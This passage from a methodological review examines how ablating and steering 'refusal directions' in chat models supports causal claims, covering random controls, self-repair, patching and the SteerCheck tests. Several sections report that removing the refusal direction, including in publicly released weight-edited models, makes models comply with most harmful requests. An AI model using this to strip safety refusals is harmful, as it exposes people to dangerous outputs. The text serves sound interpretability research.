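*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides the closest equivalent for refusal, using four chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer computed a mean-difference direction at the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues do, removed it from recorded activations, and fitted a new direction to distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

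Much of the signal at that token disappeared, with AUROC falling from about 0.99 to between 0.72 and 0.81 in one version of the test, and to as low as 0.60 in another. The remaining signal doesn't contradict the theorem about equal averages, which does not cover AUROC. The evaluation also included requests from datasets not used to compute the direction.

The result was very different at the tokens of the request. There, Llorente-Saguer summarised each request by taking the largest value of each entry across its tokens. Removing the same refusal direction at the same layer changed the AUROC of a refitted detector by no more than 0.02. The harm direction at those tokens was about 73° from the direction at the last template token, so the ablation had little effect on it.

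Llorente-Saguer also tested publicly released versions of the four models in which other people had edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. Detectors for harmful requests worked as well on these versions as on the originals, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.003.

An edited model of this kind still contains linearly readable information that a request is harmful. If it no longer refuses, we can conclude that refusal depends on a signal along the removed direction, but not that it depends on information about harm in general, because the ablation left much of that information in place. The study did not score the models' answers, so it shows what information their activations contain but not how the models use it.

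This also shows that a refit check needs a specific target. Ablation can remove the signal that starts a refusal but leave information about harm intact at the request's tokens, a few positions earlier. The probe's labels, token position and layer all have to match the claim the ablation is meant to support.

### What else the ablation removed

Even when an ablation successfully erases a direction, the argument for necessity assumes that it removed nothing else important. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* offers some evidence for this assumption in the case of refusal. It removed a refusal direction at one layer in each of three chat models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Probes for categories of moral content were 100% accurate before the removal, and so were new probes trained afterwards. In one result, refusals on a mix of borderline and harmful requests fell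 from 25% to zero, while the score on 48 moral choices changed by only 0.02. The ablation seems to have left moral understanding intact, though probes at 100% accuracy can't reveal a small loss.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed an earlier version of the whole test. They used INLP to erase grammatical information from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and then measured how well it could still predict the words in a sentence. Before the erasure, BERT predicted them with 94% accuracy.

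| Information erased | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
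| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

The results for parts of speech and named entities are fairly strong, since removing random directions did much less damage. The result for grammatical relations is weak, because the erasure left only 30 of the 768 directions and removing random directions was almost as damaging. BERT's activations also contained information about phrase boundaries, but erasing it had no harmful effect at this point in the model.

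Elazar and colleagues also checked what else they had removed by giving BERT the correct label back as an extra input and training its final step to use it. Word accuracy returned to at least 93% for parts of speech and named entities, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other useful information too.

Removing fewer directions avoids some of this damage. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left some of the information behind. LEACE, their own method, needed to remove only 17. The effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A claim about where BERT uses parts of speech therefore depended on how much unrelated information the experimenters removed.

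LEACE finds the smallest average change to the activations that makes the class averages equal. It accounts for correlations between entries, and it moves activations towards their overall average instead of towards zero. Belrose and colleagues compared it with SAL, an earlier method that also erases all the linear information, by removing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Someone using only SAL would have attributed more than twice as much damage to the removal of part-of-speech information.

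Comparing an ablation with a random control doesn't show whether the damage is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, here meaning sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that a method identifies as important for a task. Across six tasks and five models, ablating a task's circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating a different task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The average difference between the two was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing circuits and 5.4 with another.

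Circuits for different tasks shared many MLP blocks, which are presumably important for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks.

If removing a refusal direction stops more refusals than removing a random direction, that is not enough to show that the effect is specific to that direction. A useful additional test is to remove a direction for some unrelated behaviour and see whether that stops refusals too.

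### When other components compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the model can make up for some of what was removed. This is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name to the output.

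The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 above its score for the competing name. Ablating the three main heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that the main heads hardly matter. Ablating the main heads and the backups together causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grew after they removed the main heads. This measure separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the method isn't just finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

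They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, even to researchers who know both components' activations, gradients and individual ablation effects. Researchers have to remove the main component first to tell the two apart.

Removing one direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues do, blocks any backup mechanism that writes along that direction, but not one that writes along a different direction. If the model still refuses after the ablation, the direction might be irrelevant, or the model might have another way of producing refusals.

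### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that many of the components that appear to compensate were already counteracting the ablated one, and that this opposition weakens when the ablation weakens the original signal.

Researchers studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activations instead of just deleting them, using a scale based on pairs of matching true and false statements. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of −1 replaces it with the value from the partner statement, and a dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two.

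Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and both values are 2 away from it, so the dose is (activation − 4)/2. Setting the activation to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. Setting it to 0, as a standard ablation does, gives a dose of −2. This does more than remove the distinction, because it pushes the activation below its value on the false statement.

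Directional ablation has the same problem, because it always sets the component along a direction to zero. If harmful requests average 6 along a refusal direction and harmless ones average 2, ablation moves both groups to an unusual value. The model may then behave differently because the distinction is gone, because the value is unusual, or for both reasons. Setting the component to a value between the two averages would be a cleaner test.

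Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at different doses. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 16 supported the core neurons and 52, called "counterweights", opposed them. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the researchers reduced and then reversed the core signal.

A straight-line relationship between dose and effect fits opposition that is always present better than a backup that switches on only after damage. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. However, the researchers chose these directions because they promote or suppress words about truth, and the relationship was linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Constant opposition may not explain every case of self-repair. Under either explanation, the fall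 in the behaviour after an ablation can understate the removed component's contribution.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching is a common alternative to ablation. Researchers run the model on one input but replace one component's activation with its value from another input, to test whether that component is sufficient to change the decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that a patch can succeed for every component even when no single ablation does.

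Suppose a model adds up contributions from three components and a constant of 0.5. It outputs A if the total is positive and B if the total is negative. On one input, each component contributes 1, so the total is 3.5 and the model outputs A. On another, each contributes −0.5, so the total is −1 and the model outputs B.

Patching any one of the three components from the first input into the second raises its contribution from −0.5 to 1, so the total becomes 0.5 and the model switches to A. Ablating one component instead raises its contribution only from −0.5 to 0, so the total becomes −0.5 and the model still chooses B. Ablating all three raises the total to 0.5, and the model switches to A.

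Patching changes the total by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, whereas ablation removes only its contribution on the current input. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs and the total is −1, patching the component does nothing, but ablating it raises the total to 1 and switches the decision. The component looks necessary even though it contains no information about which input the model received.

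Khemais assumes that contributions add up and don't affect each other, but in a real transformer, later blocks respond to changes in earlier ones. Across 39 ablations in small trained transformers, the simplified model's predictions tended to be worse when these interactions were larger. The numerical case still shows that a component can be sufficient even if ablating it alone fails, without any self-repair.

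### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change behaviour through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A numerical version has three hidden units. The first equals the input x and has an output weight of 0. The second is always 0 and has an output weight of 2. The third equals x and has an output weight of 1. The network therefore returns x, using only the third unit.

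The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two units that normally have no effect on the output. If x is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction with the value from an input of 3 changes them to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, because the patch has turned variation in the unused first unit into activity in the dormant second unit.

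Ablation can fail in the same way. Removing this direction changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is then always 0, so the behaviour disappears even though the network never used the direction to compute its output. A refit check would reveal the problem, because x can still be read from the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into the part that can affect the output and the part that can't, then patching only along the part that can. In the toy network, this part is the second unit, which is 0 for every input, so the patch has no effect.

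The problem also occurs in a trained model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that, in the same GPT-2 task with two names, Makelov and colleagues reduced the margin between the names by 46.7% by patching one direction in an MLP block. Patching the entire block, including that direction, moved the margin by 8% the other way. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A larger effect than patching the whole block also does not prove an illusion, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had one too. The comparison is best used as a warning that more tests are needed.

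### Where to edit

Researchers often use probes and ablations to choose a layer, but the two methods can favour different layers. When Jiang tested the layers of Pythia-160M on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but removing its direction caused the largest loss at layer 7 (30 percentage points). In Mamba-130M, the probe was best at layer 23, where ablation caused a loss of less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19.

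Jiang connects this with a 2023 result from Peter Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, a form of patching that identifies the layers where a model retrieves a fact. They found that where causal tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit to change it. Likewise, the layer where an ablation has the largest effect on refusal may be a poor place to read the behaviour or to change it by training.

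## Random directions and random subspaces as controls

Suppose removing a refusal direction reduces the refusal rate from 100% to 5%. Refusal may depend on that direction, or any disturbance of that size might suppress it. Researchers test the second explanation by applying a comparable disturbance that they did not choose for its link to refusal.

### What each control rules out

A disturbance can be comparable in several ways, and each gives a different control.

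| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction (every orientation equally likely) | Any edit of this kind stops refusals | The edit may have been far smaller than the real one |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | Removing this many dimensions stops refusals | The same |
| Random change of equal size (norm-matched or variance-matched) | A change this large stops refusals | The model may be less sensitive to the random change |
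| Random direction inside the top principal components | Removing any direction with high variance stops refusals | The direction may partly overlap with the real one |
| Direction computed from shuffled labels | These prompts and this method give a disruptive direction whatever the labels | The direction may closely resemble the real one |
| Direction for an unrelated concept | Removing any meaningful direction stops refusals | The concept may affect refusal after all |

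Matching the norms of random and real vectors is useful in steering, because adding vectors of equal length changes the activation by equal amounts. In ablation, the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along the ablated direction. A fair control therefore needs random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the real one. Alternatively, researchers can measure how much the real ablation removes at each token and subtract a random vector of that length.

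In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They looked for features that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it reasoned in writing first. Subtracting these shared features lowered the probability of the model's answer. Subtracting the same number of random features had almost no effect, even when their combined length matched that of the shared features. As a completeness check, they subtracted extra random features along with the shared ones, which added very little to the effect. However, subtracting the same number of features chosen only for their high activations did slightly more damage than subtracting the shared ones, so how strongly the features were active may explain the result about as well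 as whether they were shared.

A control for a subspace has to be random in all its dimensions. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. When it replaced one of the plane's two directions with a random one, steering worsened in most models but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B. That plane still contained the refusal direction, so it was not a full control. The study also tried planes defined by two random directions.

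### How much a random subspace removes

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) writes Ph for the part of an activation h that a subspace ablation removes, where the matrix P projects onto the subspace. For a random k-dimensional subspace, a symmetry argument gives the average size of Ph.

Draw d random directions q₁, …, q_d that are perpendicular to each other, where d is the number of entries in h, and let the first k of them span the subspace. All d directions together span the whole space, so by Pythagoras's theorem

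(q₁·h)² + (q₂·h)² + … + (q_d·h)² = |h|²

No direction is special, so each of the d terms has the same average, |h|²/d. The ablation removes the first k terms, which on average amount to

(k/d) |h|²

| Dimensions removed | Share of squared length removed | Share of length left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4,096 | 0.024% | 99.99% |
| 100 of 4,096 | 2.4% | 98.8% |
| 100 of 128 | 78% | 47% |

Removing 100 random directions did so much damage in Jiang's small networks because their residual streams had 128 entries, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

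A single random direction is a weak control. Researchers choose a refusal direction because harmful and harmless activations differ along it, so it may contain a substantial part of the activation. A random direction contains almost none of it, so removing it would probably not change the model's behaviour, even if the model's refusals were quite fragile.

Random directions in the span of the top principal components are a harder test than isotropic random directions. If ten components account for half of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction in their span accounts for 5% of the total variance on average, about 205 times as much as an isotropic one.

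### Comparing the best with the best

Researchers usually test more than one candidate direction. With five token positions and 32 layers, there are 160 mean-difference directions. Arditi and colleagues keep the one that controls refusal best on a validation set, and later studies often do the same.

Suppose a random direction has a 1% chance of causing some large drop in refusals. A single random direction will rarely cause the drop, but the probability that at least one of 160 independent ones does is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 80%. The best of 160 real candidates should therefore be compared with the best of 160 random ones, one for each position and layer, chosen by the same score. This may be slightly too strict, because real directions at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which gives the search fewer independent chances.

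Testing the selected direction on new prompts removes any luck that came from the validation prompts, but not any advantage that came from choosing the layer. Some layers may be easier to disrupt than others, and a search will tend to find them, while a random direction at an arbitrary layer lacks that advantage.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, in four chat models. Raj chose the layers where the real vectors had the largest effect, then tested random vectors at the same layers and strengths. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on new ones, so little of the effect was due to chance. The random vectors had almost no effect on average. This is good evidence that the real vectors matter at those layers, but Raj did not search for the layers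 where the random vectors had the largest effect.

### How many random draws are enough

If researchers test B random directions and b of them do at least as well as the real one, the permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

The formula counts the real direction as one of the B + 1 draws. If it had been drawn at random like the others, it would be equally likely to take any rank, and the formula gives the probability that it would rank at least as high as it did.

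With B random draws, p cannot be lower than 1/(1 + B), however strong the effect. The minimum is 0.05 for 19 draws and 0.01 for 99. For a single random direction it is 0.5, so a comparison with only one random direction can never give a significant result in this test.

Many studies use few random draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors. Its main effect varies little between them, from 4.84 to 5.06 in standardised units, but five draws cannot give a p-value below 0.17. Raj uses 20 draws of each kind, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.048, and treats the comparison as descriptive.

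The same formula applies when researchers shuffle labels and repeat the whole analysis. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) trained a probe with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples, so it could fit almost any labels. Jalal-Kamali therefore shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated every step, including the choice of the probe's settings, so the p-value takes that choice into account. From layer 16 onwards, the real probe was more accurate than all 200 shuffled ones, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

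### SteerCheck

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of control in one experiment. It studied steering instead of ablation, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) instead of refusal, but the same controls can be used when ablating a refusal direction.

Their real vector, meant to make the model less sycophantic, was a mean difference over pairs of examples, taken at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored it on 128 questions, each with two possible answers, by how far it moved the model towards the desired one.

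They first scaled every steering vector to have about the same effect on unrelated text. They measured this effect on neutral prompts as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if steering changes nothing. After scaling, every vector's divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. Giving the vectors equal lengths would not have achieved this, because the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

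The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The table shows how 320 vectors of each control type compared. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that matched the real effect | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
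|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Inside the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25% |

The p-values include a correction for testing against three controls, which multiplies the smallest one by three. With the 100 draws that Luo and colleagues first tried, the lowest possible corrected value was 3/101, or about 0.03. The real vector beat the first two controls but not the shuffled labels at the threshold of 0.01 they had set in advance. It would have beaten all three at the more common threshold of 0.05.

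The k/d formula explains the isotropic cosines. The squared cosine with any fixed vector averages 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for roughly 5,000 dimensions. For random vectors drawn from the eight-dimensional subspace, the average squared cosine is one eighth of the share of the real vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. Since 8 × 0.338² is about 0.91, that share is roughly nine tenths. Because the subspace is so small and contains most of the real vector, random vectors drawn from it will often overlap with that vector.

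The results for shuffled labels are more surprising. To shuffle, the researchers swapped the two examples in each pair with probability one half and averaged the differences again. This made the average smaller but did not necessarily remove the signal, and they then rescaled the vector to produce the required disturbance. If every pair differed by the same vector u, a shuffle might give 0.1u or −0.2u, and rescaling would turn the first into the real vector at full strength and the second into its reverse.

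Real pairs also differ in other ways, which makes the shuffled vectors less similar to the real one. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (typical size of the pair differences along their average direction) / (typical length of the pair differences)

where "typical" means the root mean square. If each difference has 3 units along the average direction and 4 units across it, its length is 5 and A is 0.6. In the experiment A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more data does not help. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

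All four shuffled vectors that matched the real effect had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector. The failure against this control therefore mostly shows that near-copies of the vector work nearly as well as the vector itself. Luo and colleagues note that the p-value can still be valid, provided the two examples in a pair would be interchangeable if the vector had no special effect. But a control with so many near-copies is a poor test of whether the effect depends on the labels. They recommend reporting the cosines with every such control, which requires no further model runs.

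This also weakens one of Raj's comparisons, in which vectors from shuffled labels had an average effect close to zero. About half of the shuffled vectors point backwards, so their effects cancel when averaged, even if many are nearly as strong as the real vector.

Luo and colleagues also compared the effect of all 960 control vectors with their alignment to the real vector. Vectors nearly perpendicular to the real one had 29% of its effect on average. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 (an angle of 73°) had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. The real vector can therefore have a larger effect than every isotropic one without being the only direction that works, or even the best one.

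Luo and colleagues also built vectors with a known cosine to the gradient, the direction along which the score rises fastest. A cosine of only 0.07 was enough to produce a larger effect than any of the 320 isotropic control vectors. The real vector's cosine with the gradient was only 0.15.

Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly the opposite of its normal effect, which is strong evidence against a general disturbance. This check takes little compute, and other vectors can fail it. In Raj's tests with free-form answers, steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering away from it did the same, so the disturbance itself is the likelier cause. Ablation has no exact equivalent of this check, because a direction and its reverse give the same projection.

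The sycophancy vector failed SteerCheck overall. Luo and colleagues also required the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects to beat the controls, in case the vector helped on average but did harm on some questions. That effect was −1.5, which did not beat any of the three controls. Luo and colleagues did not establish how large an effect must be for this requirement to detect it, so the failure is hard to interpret.

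To check that a vector can pass the full test, they ran it on vectors for continuing English text in French. These passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. They used 999 draws of each control and swapped exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16, which cancels whatever all the pairs share. Even so, all three passes would become uncertain if the examples in a pair were slightly less interchangeable than the test assumes.

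Comparison with random vectors also can't show what a real vector represents. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In both models and with both scoring methods, the sycophancy vector increased support for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of these four cases, it also reduced support for the correct answer when the user was right. Those vectors seem to make the model disagree with users whether or not the users are mistaken, and a vector that does this could still outperform any number of random ones.

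The results were also mixed beyond the original questions. When Luo and colleagues built new vectors from a different set of factual claims, the score improved reliably only in Qwen, and accuracy didn't improve reliably in any of the three models. When people rated free-form answers to mistaken users, the vector raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek but by less than 2 in Qwen.

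### An ablation with three arms

Jalal-Kamali used a random direction as a control in an ablation. The behaviour studied was Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to ask a clarifying question when given a mildly awkward request, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model did this for 42 of 100 prompts.

Jalal-Kamali computed the mean-difference direction between these prompts and the others at layer 40, using half of the prompts, and removed it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half. The halves were then swapped and the procedure repeated. Each test compared no ablation, ablation of the fitted direction and ablation of a random direction.

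| Result, out of 50 prompts | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, no ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Clarifying questions, fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Clarifying questions, random direction removed | 19 | 23 |
| Answers whose wording changed when the random direction was removed | 42 | 44 |

Removing the random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour almost the same. The changed wording shows that the ablation was running and that the small effect on behaviour was not due to a programming error.

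Ablating a random direction and ablating the fitted direction could both change the model's output without disturbing its activations by similar amounts. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a tiny disturbance could change a close choice between tokens and alter all the text after it. At layer 40, activations had a median length of 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions, so ablating a random direction would typically remove a component of about 12.1/√8,192, or 0.13. Ablating the fitted direction may have removed much more.

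The statistics are similarly limited because each test used only one random direction. In the first test, 14 prompts changed from a clarifying question to another response when Jalal-Kamali removed the fitted direction, and only 2 changed the other way (p = 0.004). In the second, 18 changed and none changed the other way. These results make chance variation between prompts an unlikely explanation, but they do not compare the fitted direction with the range of possible random ones.

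The directions fitted to the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, although they came from different prompts. Adding the first direction increased the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it reduced the share to zero, so the direction almost certainly affects the behaviour. Comparing it with random directions of the same variance, or with a direction for some other feature of the prompts, would help to show how specific that effect is.

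### Matched controls for attention heads

The same reasoning applies to components other than directions. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The model's task was to continue a repeated four-word sequence, so after "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄. w₁ w₂ w₃" it should write w₄.

Huang first found an error in an existing program for removing heads. An attention block mixes its heads' outputs through a matrix before adding them to the residual stream. The program zeroed part of the block's final output, which removed a mixture of all the heads. The correct method zeroes one head's output before the mixing. The effects measured by the two methods were almost unrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A control can't correct this kind of error if it uses the same faulty program.

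With the correct method, Huang used 100 examples to choose the five most important heads and another 100 to test them. Removing a head from this group reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, making the word about a third less likely. The average reduction was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers. None of these sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads, so p was 1/1,001 in both comparisons.

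The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on the two sets of examples (correlation 0.974). When a ranking is that stable, the top five heads will beat almost any random five, even if they are heads that every task needs, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Four of the five were in the first two layers, which would fit with their being needed for every task.

Huang therefore tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for simple sums. The difference was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. For GPT-2 itself, the evidence shows that the heads matter for copying but not that they are specific to it.

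In the arithmetic test, GPT-2 got every sum wrong even before the ablation, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore used log-probabilities, which could still change. Refusal rates are similarly insensitive near 0% or 100%, where a control may weaken refusal considerably without turning any answer into compliance.

### When random or unrelated vectors weaken refusal

Random changes to activations can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations of several open chat models. The models refused all 100 harmful test requests without steering, but random vectors raised the average harmful compliance rate to 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so they do not explain the increase.

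These vectors were large compared with the activations, so adding them disturbed the model far more than removing one random direction would. The result mainly affects steering studies, which can't assume that the harmful compliance rate under a random vector is zero. If a study's own vector produces a rate of 5%, a random vector of the same length may produce a rate just as high. The rate also varied with the model, layer and strength, so the control has to match the study on all three.

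Korznikov and colleagues found similar rates when they added sparse-autoencoder features, including some for harmless concepts such as brand identity. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors learned from harmless data for purposes such as producing JSON output also weakened refusal. By contrast, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), adding a hallucination vector during fine-tuning to prevent that trait reduced the harmful compliance rate by 39 to 85 percentage points in three models, while general knowledge scores hardly changed.

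One possible explanation is that such vectors partly overlap with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness in six chat models. In five of the models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed harmful compliance on adversarial prompts. Compliance rose with vectors pointing against the refusal direction and fell with those pointing along it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation.

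Li and colleagues then subtracted the refusal component from each vector before adding it. This reduced the change in harmful compliance by only 11–25% on average, though it should have eliminated the change if the overlap fully explained it. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the missing component. Either could be right, but the overlap seems more useful for predicting the effect than for explaining it.

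Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the features that led to harmful compliance. The two findings are compatible if a vector can disrupt refusal in more than one way. The studies also used different kinds of vectors. A vector computed as the mean difference between answers that show a trait and answers that don't may be more likely to include a component related to refusal.

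A direction for an unrelated concept is therefore not necessarily a neutral control. It helps to test several such directions, because some may weaken refusal while others strengthen it, and to report each one's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. These findings come from adding vectors, so an ablation study would also need to remove the unrelated directions and measure the effect.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes an optimisation that finds a single direction within a steering vector whose removal restores safety with little loss of the vector's intended effect. This may be useful for deploying steered models, but applying it to a control vector would undermine the control. If researchers adjust a vector until it no longer affects refusal, they can't use it to test whether an ordinary vector of the same size would.

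## The single refusal direction

Most research on refusal directions builds on one experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model they found a single direction that affected refusal. Removing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

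### Removing and adding the direction

For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the mean-difference direction at every layer and at every template token after the request. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one direction, which had to weaken refusal when removed, cause it when added and have little other effect. They then tested it on new requests.

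*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal by removing it at every layer and token position and giving the models 100 harmful requests. The intact models refused nearly all of them. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction reduced the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classed as safe from 97% to 15%. Some answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B explained that it is round.

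In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the vector only at the layer it came from was sufficient to make the models refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Editing the weights can make the removal permanent, with the same effect on the model's computations. Arditi and colleagues also tested these edited models on 159 harmful requests, and a classifier judged the responses. The table gives harmful compliance rates with and without the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

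| Model | Intact, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes a helpful assistant. With its usual system prompt, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to just 4.4% of requests even after the direction was removed. The model can evidently avoid harmful answers in some other way when instructed to, so the direction isn't always necessary for safe behaviour.

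The wording of the prompt does not fully explain the difference between the families. Giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models reduced harmful compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. Across 12 varied system prompts, harmful compliance averaged 30.0% (standard deviation 23.3 points) for the edited Llama 2 7B and 76.7% (5.9 points) for Qwen 7B. Llama 2 may follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does.

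### Effects on general ability

Removing the refusal direction lowered scores only slightly on most benchmarks. Averaged over the 13 models, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 0.8 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The largest drop on either benchmark was in Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the exception. Accuracy fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and 3.2 on average. If removing the direction had no effect and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 falling would be 1 in 8,192.

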